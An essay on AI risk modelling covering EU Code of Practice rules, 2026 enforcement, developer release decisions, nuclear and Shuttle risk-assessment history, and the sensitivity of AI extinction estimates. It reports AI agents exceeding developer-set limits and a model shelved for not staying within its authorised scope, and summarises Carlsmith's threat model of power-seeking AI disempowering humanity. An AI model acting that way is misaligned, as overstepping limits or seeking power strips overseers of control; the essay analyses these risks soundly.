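Before a release, a developer's leadership must decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Signatories of the Code may release a model only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, take steps such as withholding the model or restricting access, and assess the risks again. In their report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, they must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities.

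Suppose AI helps with two of the three steps in an attack, and the developer has time to build a safeguard for only one of them. A risk model can show which safeguard would help most.

| | Getting in | Moving through the network | Doing damage | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| AI without safeguards | 60% | 40% | 30% | 7.2% |
| Safeguard at the first step | 50% | 40% | 30% | 6% |
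| Safeguard at the last step | 60% | 40% | 10% | 2.4% |

The developer should protect the last step, even if the experts are badly wrong about the middle one. If the chance of moving through the network is 20% instead of 40%, every figure in the last column halves and the order stays the same. Whether 2.4% is low enough is harder to judge, because that depends on how many people attack and how much damage they do. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can disagree widely about total damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. Current models are therefore more useful for choosing between safeguards than for showing that a safeguard is sufficient.

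Even the ranking assumes that attackers don't adapt. If a developer blocks help with the last step, some attackers will turn to another company's system. Most current models describe one typical attack against fixed defences, so they would leave out such switching.

### Choosing evaluations

Evaluation teams at companies and government institutes have to choose which tests to build. A risk model lists the skills an attacker needs, and the team can compare that list with existing tests. For example, neither benchmark behind SaferAI's phishing model tested the ability to deceive people. A funder who noticed this might pay for a test of deception instead of another set of hacking exercises.

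Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues broadly agreed that test developers should tailor their tests to particular risk scenarios. They also welcomed more realistic tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests on simulated networks.

Most of this benefit comes from building scenarios. A team can often find an untested step without estimating any probabilities, and experienced evaluators may already know where the gaps are. Probability estimates become useful when there isn't enough money to fill every gap, because they indicate which missing test concerns the step that adds most to the harm.

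### Settling disagreements

Suppose two experts' estimates of the yearly chance that someone uses AI to start an epidemic differ by a factor of 100 (again an invented figure). A regulator can use a risk model to see where the difference comes from.

| | Attackers per year | Chance that an attacker makes the virus with AI | Chance that it starts an epidemic | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
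| Expert A | 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts agree about what AI can do but disagree about how many people would attempt an attack and how easily the virus would spread. A laboratory study of uplift could change both totals but would leave them 100 times apart. A funder who wants to narrow the gap should pay for research on past attackers or on how outbreaks begin.

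This works only if both experts accept the same list of steps. If one of them expects the main danger to come from an AI system acting on its own, the table won't show that disagreement.

### Persuading policymakers

Jan and Charbel also see risk models as a tool for advocacy. Their example is a claim that releasing a particular AI model would kill 10,000 people in expectation through engineered pandemics. A minister who believed this would have a much clearer reason to act than one who had heard only that AI might be dangerous.

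An expected-deaths figure leaves out information a minister needs. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion deaths both come to 10,000 expected deaths, but a government might prepare for them differently. The source of the estimate also matters. Using language models to simulate experts is cheaper than consulting human specialists, but Jackson and colleagues warn that policymakers may be more sceptical of the models.

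Persuasion is the least reliable of the five benefits, because people can find a wrong number as convincing as a right one. It should count in favour of risk modelling only to the extent that it leads policymakers to make better decisions.

### The argument from regulation

Jan and Charbel think outsiders could have unusual influence over risk modelling because of how the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is worded. Measure 3.3 commits signatories to "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", build on their own risk scenarios, and take into account what they have learned from evaluations and other sources.

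The glossary defines the state of the art only in general terms, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as what the providers of the most advanced models accept as best. A company therefore can't meet the standard just by doing what its competitors do. If an outside researcher publishes a better method, that method becomes part of the state of the art, and signatories should in principle adopt it.

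Jan and Charbel conclude that the Code would "in theory" require companies to use such a paper, and that the AI Office should keep a model off the EU market if its developer ignores relevant public work. They see less opportunity in the Code's other requirements, because they think companies already have decent safety frameworks that outsiders can do little to change, and that many researchers already work on evaluations and safeguards.

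The rest of the Code weakens this argument. The glossary describes risk modelling as specifying the pathways by which a risk could materialise, which doesn't require numbers. Measure 3.4, on estimating risk, allows numbers but also accepts a verbal score such as "moderate". A company could therefore adopt the best published method of drawing up scenarios without ever assigning a probability to one. The Code also accepts other methods if a company can show that they are at least as safe.

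The Code does not specify who decides when a new method has become the state of the art. Signatories make the first judgement and must keep a record of their reasons, which the AI Office can ask to see. Until the field agrees on which methods are state of the art, a company could easily defend its choice. Jan and Charbel recognise the problem and suggest workshops and expert surveys to build agreement.

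Researchers probably have a better chance of getting a risk model used if they go through the AI Office. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take account of relevant information from the AI Office, its Scientific Panel and other initiatives the AI Office has endorsed. The requirement to gather other outside information is looser, and literature reviews are only one of the suggested methods. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Signatories would find it much harder to ignore a risk model the panel recommended than one on a researcher's website.

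The Code also applies only to developers that sign it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Developers that haven't signed must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

### Enforcement since August 2026

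The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these companies on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

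Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Mondaq does not list risk modelling among the topics, although a question about safety could include it. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) links the figure of 30 to safety and security instead, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. It adds that the requests do not establish that any company broke the rules.

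The Commission has also responded to incidents in which AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set. A spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

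These events support part of Jan and Charbel's case. The rules now have force, and companies have reason to care whether the AI Office accepts their methods. But the early effort seems to have gone into evaluations, security and monitoring. The Commission seems very unlikely to recall a model only because its developer used last year's risk modelling method. A weak risk model would more likely count against a company that was already in trouble for something else.

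Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether anyone has used their work. Signatories give the AI Office a full report on each model, including the results of their risk modelling, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. Jan and Charbel gave no example of a company adopting an outside risk model, so their argument rests on the wording of the Code. Anyone funding work on this basis could first ask a signatory or the AI Office what it would need in order to use the results.

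Outsiders have also written material for companies to adapt. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's framework might look like under the Code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, says it doesn't consider the example state of the art.

### How developers decided in 2026

On 1 September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, its largest release of the year, was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later, but only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Crossing the threshold led to restrictions on access but did not stop the release. A risk model could help decide how strict those restrictions should be, because that depends on who would misuse the system and how much damage they would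 do.

The later decision to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra had a different basis. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The reported reason was this behaviour and included no estimate of the harm the model might cause. OpenAI may have made such estimates privately, but a company doesn't need one to see that a model that exceeds its permissions isn't ready.

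Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, gives risk assessment a larger role and relies partly on regular Risk Reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the same revision dropped the company's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under such a policy, even an accurate estimate of serious harm might not stop development.

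These cases suggest that developers do not yet base release decisions on expected harm. Risk models might still have affected earlier choices, such as where OpenAI set its Critical level or which tests it ran. This gives funders a reason to favour risk models that help with safeguards and evaluations, because developers can use those results without first agreeing to a limit on harm.

### Private models and help for attackers

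One objection to building public risk models is that companies may already have good private ones. Jan and Charbel reply that outsiders can criticise and improve a public model, and that companies have little incentive to produce more or better models. Their point about incentives is plausible, since a company bears only part of the harm its systems cause and a worrying estimate could delay a profitable release. But it doesn't show that outsiders would produce better models, because companies know much more about their own safeguards and how people try to misuse their systems.

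Outsiders can avoid duplicating this work by supplying information that companies lack. A developer has no special knowledge of how many criminal gangs exist or how well hospitals defend their networks. Caputo and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes should provide this information, while companies continue to evaluate capabilities. Every developer could then combine a public baseline with its private data. This would be useful even if each already had a good model, and it would make their results easier to compare.

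Jan and Charbel don't answer the objection that published models may help attackers. A good risk model identifies the step where attackers most often fail and where AI would help them most. Defenders need this information to choose safeguards, but attackers could use it to decide where to seek help.

The danger of publishing a risk model varies by field. SaferAI's cyber models take their steps from a public catalogue of attack methods, so a ransomware gang would probably learn little from them. But few people know which steps of a biological attack are hardest, and a single success could kill a great many people. A detailed public model of such an attack could do more harm than it prevented by improving decisions.

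Researchers can reduce the risk by giving different readers different amounts of detail, which Jackson and colleagues call tiered disclosure. They might publish the method, the total and its range, and show the individual steps only to vetted experts and regulators. Similarly, the Code lets signatories remove details from their public summaries if publishing them would undermine safeguards.

However, restricting access to a risk model prevents outsiders from correcting its steps, so it loses much of the scrutiny that Jan and Charbel give as the advantage of public work. A restricted model is also less likely to become a standard that companies must follow, unless the AI Office or its Scientific Panel can examine it in private. A team that plans to model biological attacks should therefore arrange for one of them to review the work privately before it starts.

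## Whether risk modelling made other industries safer

People who want more risk modelling for AI often point to older industries. Touzet and colleagues write that nuclear power and aviation achieved "dramatic safety gains" partly by building risk management around rigorous modelling. If they are right, a funder has some reason to expect similar gains in AI. Nuclear power is the best test of the claim, because engineers there have used probabilistic risk assessment for half a century and the American regulator has documented its early failures.

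### The Reactor Safety Study

Until the 1970s, American regulators didn't calculate how likely a reactor accident was. Designers listed the accidents they considered credible, such as a burst cooling pipe, and showed that the plant could withstand each one. Many experts assumed that a reactor had about a one in a million chance of a meltdown each year, but they had little to base this on. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts in the 1960s to calculate the probability of a major accident. One gave a yearly figure of up to 1 in 500, and the other gave a range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. Regulatory staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, concluded that the estimates were useless.

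In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to try again. Nearly 60 people worked on his study. It took three years and cost $3m, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *The Reactor Safety Study*. That is roughly $20m in today's money. The team used fault trees and event trees to work out how pumps, valves, power supplies and operators could fail in combination, and estimated the probabilities largely from records of component failures.

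The commission hoped for reassurance. In May 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen put the chance of a core melt with serious health effects at one in a million. The August 1974 draft put the overall probability of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times the usual assumption. Most of the risk came from small coolant leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once, whereas regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

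This result is good evidence that building a risk model can teach people something, because it contradicted what the model's sponsors wanted to hear. But the idea wasn't entirely new. Wellock notes that General Electric had argued in the 1960s that regulators were overlooking small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation, published the final version in October 1975 as WASH-1400. In its press release, the NRC claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It also put a nearby resident's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion. Critics attacked the calculations and the confident tone, and the chairman of a congressional committee asked for an independent review.

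The physicist Harold Lewis led the seven reviewers. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the uncertainty was much larger than Rasmussen's team had stated. The team had too little data for many components, used some wrong statistical methods and could not properly quantify failures with a common cause. It had also ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which would make the estimates too high. The reviewers doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, and complained that the study's report was so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it.

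They still called fault trees and event trees sound and told the NRC to use them more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever confidently show that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and declared the overall risk figure unreliable. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress the statement along with new instructions to staff. Staff could use the method to compare designs or kinds of accident and to decide what to research and inspect, but they could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a regulatory decision. The *New York Times* headline read "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", although the NRC had kept the method. In reply to a letter dated five days after the statement, the NRC insisted that it had not withdrawn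 its support.

### Three Mile Island and later adoption

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps in the secondary cooling system failed, and so did the backup pumps. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open, so the reactor slowly lost coolant. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, which misled the operators into shutting down pumps that the core needed.

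*WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, compares the accident with the study's predictions. Rasmussen's team had correctly predicted that a small leak could lead to core damage and that the containment building would hold in such a case. But it had not identified the sequence that occurred, in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps, and it had analysed a different manufacturer's reactor.

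The study was right about small leaks and human error, but that didn't prevent the accident. The NRC had known of the findings since 1975, yet six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that its research and regulation still didn't reflect them.

After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the NRC funded research on human error, fires and earthquakes to fill gaps that reviewers had found. In 1988 the NRC required plants to prepare for a complete loss of alternating-current power, 13 years after Rasmussen's team had identified this as an important route to a meltdown. The rule is one of the clearest links between a risk model and a safety requirement, although engineers could have seen the danger of a power failure without calculating its probability.

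A 1990 study of five plants used 15 more years of data than Rasmussen had and estimated a somewhat lower risk. In 1995 the NRC decided to increase its use of probabilistic risk assessment as far as methods and data allowed, and in 1998 it published a guide for operators who wanted to use it to justify changes to their plants. The NRC uses risk estimates to supplement its older rules, which still require plants to withstand a fixed list of accidents regardless of each accident's calculated probability.

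### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The world's reactors have run long enough for a rough check of the risk estimates. Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014) counted eight commercial reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Other authors get different rates because they disagree about what qualifies as core damage and whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 were one accident or three. The table compares Raju's count with those in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* and the book chapter *General Conclusions*, and also gives Rose and Sweeting's estimated rate.

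| Source | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Multiple of the 1974 estimate (1 in 17,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring the limits* | 3 to 5 | 10,000 to 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 3 to 9 |
| Rose and Sweeting | – | – | 1 in 3,704 | 5 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 | 9 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | Over 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 9 |
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,309 | 13 |

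On these counts, meltdowns have been between 3 and 13 times as frequent as Rasmussen's draft implied. That is a large error for setting insurance premiums, but the old assumption of one in a million was much further off.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Rasmussen, because his team analysed two American plants, while the worldwide total includes Chernobyl and other designs the team never examined. Only one accident on Raju's list, Three Mile Island, happened in the United States. If the true rate were one meltdown per 17,000 reactor-years, there would have been about a 21% chance of at least one in the first 4,000 reactor-years of American operation, so one accident is too little to show that the estimate was wrong. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the industry, argued that Rasmussen's figures understated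 the risk by a factor of four at most, and more probably overstated it.

The accident record fits some later claims less well. Raju quotes manufacturers' estimates for two newer designs, which put the yearly chance of core damage at about 1 in 1.4 million and 1 in 2 million. At those rates, the world's reactors would be expected to have had about 0.01 accidents by the end of 2012, but they had eight. Raju concludes that the estimates can't be right, even allowing for steady improvements in safety. But none of the eight accidents involved the new designs, so the record gives reason to doubt the manufacturers' methods but doesn't directly test their estimates.

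This dispute intensified after Fukushima. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that probabilistic assessments greatly underestimate the risk. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) describe the NRC's side in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*. George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, worried that critics oversimplified by comparing worldwide statistics with estimates for particular plants.

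Fukushima is also a simple example of how an estimate can be far too low. The site had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju supposes that each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year and that they fail independently. The chance that exactly 12 fail in the same year is then about 1 in 85 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. Underestimating human error can have a similar effect, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has argued that risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by plant workers than operating experience shows.

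### The Space Shuttle

NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s but backed away from them, according to Bartel, because the results were so uncertain. After the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. Feynman pointed out that on management's figure NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

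The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003.

| Assumed chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |

The engineers were much closer, but even they may have been too optimistic about the early years. As the programme ended in 2011, NASA analysts used a probabilistic model to estimate that the risk per flight had fallen from roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights to about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If the early risk was 1 in 10, NASA had only about an 8% chance of completing the 24 successful flights that came before the loss of *Challenger*.

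The Shuttle is weaker evidence for risk modelling than it may seem. Management's figure did not come from a serious risk model, so the episode mainly shows the danger of letting managers choose a number. The engineers used experience and judgement to reach estimates that were roughly right. NASA's later estimates drew on the flight record, including both losses, so their agreement with that record does not show that the method could have predicted it. The accidents themselves prompted some of the most important repairs, such as the redesign of the booster joints after *Challenger*.

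### Seven teams, one chemical plant

If a method measures risk reliably, competent teams should get similar answers for the same plant. A European project called ASSURANCE, which Kurt Lauridsen and colleagues summarised in 2002, asked seven teams to analyse one ammonia storage facility. Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by orders of magnitude. The teams agreed much more closely on which accidents would be worst.

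Differences of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose a regulator allows an accident frequency of at most 1 in 100,000 a year. The same plant would fail if one team estimated 1 in 10,000 and pass if another estimated 1 in 1 million. An owner who knew how the teams tended to work could choose the one more likely to produce a passing estimate.

Around 1970, nuclear regulators asked how often a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed. General Electric, which sold reactors, claimed less than 1 in 400 trillion. According to Wellock, experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated the chance at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

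ASSURANCE also found that ranking accidents by a probabilistic method could give completely different priorities from ranking them by their consequences alone. This is a reason for caution about using risk models for ranking, which the NRC's 1979 instructions permitted. A ranking is reliable only when it doesn't depend on the frequencies that the teams disagreed about. In the earlier example of a three-step attack, a large error in the middle step didn't change the order of the safeguards because it affected every option equally. When two unrelated accidents are compared, an error in one frequency may not affect the other equally, so it could change their order.

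### Submarines certified without probabilities

The US Navy took a different approach after the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. It set up SUBSAFE, a programme which certifies that a submarine can keep water out and recover if flooding begins. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes the programme in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning facts from observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. For a weld in a seawater pipe, this would include records of the material, the welder's qualifications and the inspection. The Navy doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessment as evidence for certification, even when a record is missing, because nobody can check a probability of failure by inspecting the boat. It also audits the work regularly and separates the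 managers responsible for cost and schedule from the people who can refuse certification.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

This seems to conflict with Touzet and colleagues, who include submarines among five sectors that combine probabilistic methods with deterministic ones (fixed requirements that a design must meet). Both accounts could be correct, since the Navy may use probabilities elsewhere in design or maintenance. But the part of the programme known for its safety record doesn't rely on them, so an organisation can become very safe without calculating its overall risk.

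SUBSAFE's record doesn't prove that its methods caused the improvement either, because the Navy also changed its designs, training and operating practices after 1963. The programme also had the advantage of a well-understood hazard. Engineers know how seawater gets into a hull and can test a pipe at the pressure it will face. AI developers have no comparable test for most dangerous behaviour, and researchers cannot yet prove that a large AI system will stay within set limits.

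### What reviewers have concluded

Reviews of the wider evidence have been sceptical. Rae, McDermid and Alexander argued in *The Science and Superstition of Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2012) that the field had not shown its numbers to be accurate enough for the decisions based on them. In 2017, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers reviewed the research on whether quantitative risk analysis is valid. They found far less research on that question than the method's wide use would justify, and little evidence that the method achieves its claimed purposes.

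Defenders of risk modelling rely mainly on cases. In *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004), Apostolakis argued that analysts had found practical ways to improve safety in nuclear plants, spacecraft and a chemical weapons incinerator. He recommended using the results of these assessments alongside traditional safety requirements and thought independent review was essential. Keller and Modarres, in a 2005 history written as a tribute to Rasmussen, credited probabilistic assessment with forcing plant operators to write down previously unstated assumptions.

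The sceptics have the better case on accuracy. Seven teams whose estimates differ by orders of magnitude can't all be right, though Apostolakis's argument doesn't require them to be, since he never proposed that regulators rely on the numbers alone. The defenders are more convincing when they point to weaknesses that engineers found and fixed using risk models. But an experienced engineer who spent the same months inspecting the plant with a checklist might have found the same faults, and nobody seems to have tested this.

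The cases that defenders of risk modelling cite are reason enough to try it, but giving it a larger share of the budget would require evidence that it finds more problems, or more serious ones, than other safety work at the same cost.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators and regulators adopted probabilistic methods in the same years that they changed many other things, including training, control rooms and how plants shared information about faults. The NRC's reply to the Union of Concerned Scientists lists defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster) and large safety margins as the cornerstones of the agency's older safety philosophy. Both were in place before Rasmussen began, and either could explain much of the safety record. Companies that invest in risk models may also be more careful in general.

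Meltdowns are so rare that even a large improvement is hard to detect. The world's reactors accumulate about 450 reactor-years annually. If the chance of a meltdown is 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, an average decade will have 2.25 meltdowns, and about 1 decade in 10 will have none. If a new method halves the risk, about 1 decade in 3 will have none. Ten years without a meltdown would be encouraging but could easily happen without any improvement. Rose and Sweeting looked for signs that the industry had learned from past accidents and found little or no effect, depending on which list of accidents they used.

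Analysts can estimate safety from models instead of waiting for accidents, but it is circular to use those estimates as evidence that risk modelling improved safety. For example, a report from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency traces the improvement from older to newer reactor designs by comparing their calculated frequencies of core damage. Those calculations may be right, but they can't show that calculating risk made reactors safer.

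Aviation has much better statistics because it has far more flights and, in earlier decades, had many more crashes. Regulators set numerical targets for failures of aircraft systems, and manufacturers analyse their designs against them. But investigators also recovered wreckage, found causes and required repairs across whole fleets. Airlines improved pilot training, and engines became more reliable. The fall in accidents shows that the whole system worked, but not how much risk modelling contributed.

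### What AI lacks

Even if modelling made reactors safer, the benefit might not carry over to AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical probabilistic assessment assumes analysts can specify in advance most of the ways a system could fail. A reactor has one main function and a known set of parts, whereas general-purpose AI systems do many kinds of work in settings their developers never saw, and they can fail while producing answers that look correct.

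A reactor's pumps and valves also have failure records, which engineers can use to estimate how often similar parts will fail. As Touzet and colleagues explain, developers don't assemble an AI system from parts whose individual functions they understand. Training adjusts billions of internal values at once, so an AI system has no equivalent of a valve with a known failure rate. Operators may run the same reactor for 40 years and improve its risk model throughout, whereas AI developers often replace their leading system within months, so part of its risk model may be out of date before anyone has corrected it.

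Most of the nuclear calculations concern accidents. Rasmussen's team did not estimate the probability of sabotage, whereas most current AI risk models focus on misuse. Records of past attacks are less reliable for predicting future attacks than records of pump failures are for predicting future failures, because attackers adapt to new safeguards.

Nuclear regulators could also tolerate mistakes in their early risk models because containment buildings and safety margins didn't depend on those models. Rasmussen's figures could be ten times too low without making any existing plant less safe. An AI developer that relaxed its safeguards because a risk model gave a low number would have no such protection against the model's errors.

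Forecasts of cyber risk can be checked sooner than forecasts of nuclear risk, because ransomware attacks are far more common than reactor meltdowns. A team that publishes a forecast of the coming year's attacks and losses could begin checking it within twelve months. Rasmussen's critics had to wait decades for enough accidents to make even a rough comparison.

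## How far the estimates depend on the model

A reader can test how much an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction depends on the model by changing the model's numbers, changing its structure, and looking for what it leaves out. Nobody can compare such an estimate with what happens, as a team can with its forecast of next year's ransomware losses. An estimate that stays within a factor of two under these tests can support a fairly close decision, but one that varies a hundredfold can support only decisions that would be right anywhere in that range.

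### Changing the numbers

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most widely discussed estimates in 2021. He asked how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power against people's intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

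| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that can plan and act strategically become feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Versions that don't seek power are much harder to build | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

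The six figures multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. He doesn't seem to have said publicly which steps he changed, so others can't tell what persuaded him.

Few people could explain why a step should get 65% rather than 60%, but small errors in the same direction have a large effect when the steps' probabilities are multiplied together. Lowering every step by 5 percentage points gives 3.0%, and raising every step by 5 points gives 8.4%. A change of 10 points gives 1.6% or 12.7%, with the last step capped at 100% in the higher case.

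Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. The reviewers' median overall probability was 9.15%, according to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's steps into an interactive model as part of the MTAIR project. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002% (David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). A few reviewers gave no overall probability because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps.

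The project also fitted a curve to the reviewers' answers. On that curve, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%. The curve may understate the disagreement, because the project fitted each step separately, and a reviewer who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others.

### Four answers from one survey

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* extends the analysis of these steps by using a survey of 42 people, who estimated the probability of each step on the path to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Most of them read forums where AI risk is a regular topic, and 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. Their estimates imply an 18.7% risk of such a catastrophe if their disagreements are ignored.

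Bates then took the disagreements into account. A program picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second and so on, then multiplied them together. It repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's summary figure was 1.6%.

The results cluster at the low end because one low probability can shrink a product by a larger factor than one high probability can raise it. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% cuts the result to 0.8%, while raising one to 100% only increases it to 7.8%.

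Readers of the essay raised two important objections. The first was that mixing answers from different people creates combinations that nobody believes. A commenter imagined one expert who gives 10% at each of six steps and another who gives 99%. Multiplying the steps gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a program instead picks each step's answer at random from one of the two experts, the average result falls to 2.6%, without any new information about AI.

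Bates replied that answers to different steps were not strongly correlated in the survey, and checked by multiplying each respondent's own answers together. The other objection concerned how to average. Bates had used the geometric mean of odds, which turns each probability into odds, multiplies them all, takes the root and converts back. It gives very low estimates much more influence than a simple average does. The two choices produce four answers from the same survey:

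| | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The method of averaging changes the result by a factor of six or more, while mixing changes it by a factor of less than two. The geometric mean has a good record for pooling forecasts from people answering the same question with similar information. But the simple average is the right one for deciding how much to spend on prevention. Suppose two models seem equally plausible, and one puts the chance of a $100m loss at 1% and the other at 49%. The expected loss is $25m. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9%, and anyone who budgeted for an expected loss of $9m would spend too little.

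The survey therefore doesn't show that the risk is close to 1.6%. Bates has a stronger case for looking at the whole spread of results, because the step that separates safe cases from dangerous ones is a good subject for research. In this survey, that step was mainly whether people could contain an AI system that had gained access to powerful resources. Self-described experts put the chance that containment would fail at about 3 in 4, while the other respondents put it at roughly 1 in 2.

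### Changing the structure

All four answers still rely on Carlsmith's steps. A second essay by the same author keeps the steps but adds time. Carlsmith's model gives the chance that the path to catastrophe is completed by 2070. The new version models whether the catastrophe happens before researchers find a way to make AI reliably safe and before any unrelated disaster.

In the survey, the median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for solving the safety problem was 2060. In a model that uses only these medians, the solution always comes slightly too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the safety problem to be solved first, and modelling the two dates as a race takes their answers into account. This lowered the estimated risk from out-of-control AI by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%, without changing the probabilities of the steps.

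The race model has weaknesses that its author acknowledges. It treats safety as something that researchers solve completely on one date, whereas partial solutions seem more likely, and it assumes that they are short of time, when they could be short of money or skilled people. The estimated risk fell again in a rough extra version, where people could also avoid disaster by developing a reliable test for unsafe systems before handing them power. The author could not tell which version was right, and presented the essay as evidence that people were arguing about the numbers and neglecting the structure of the models.

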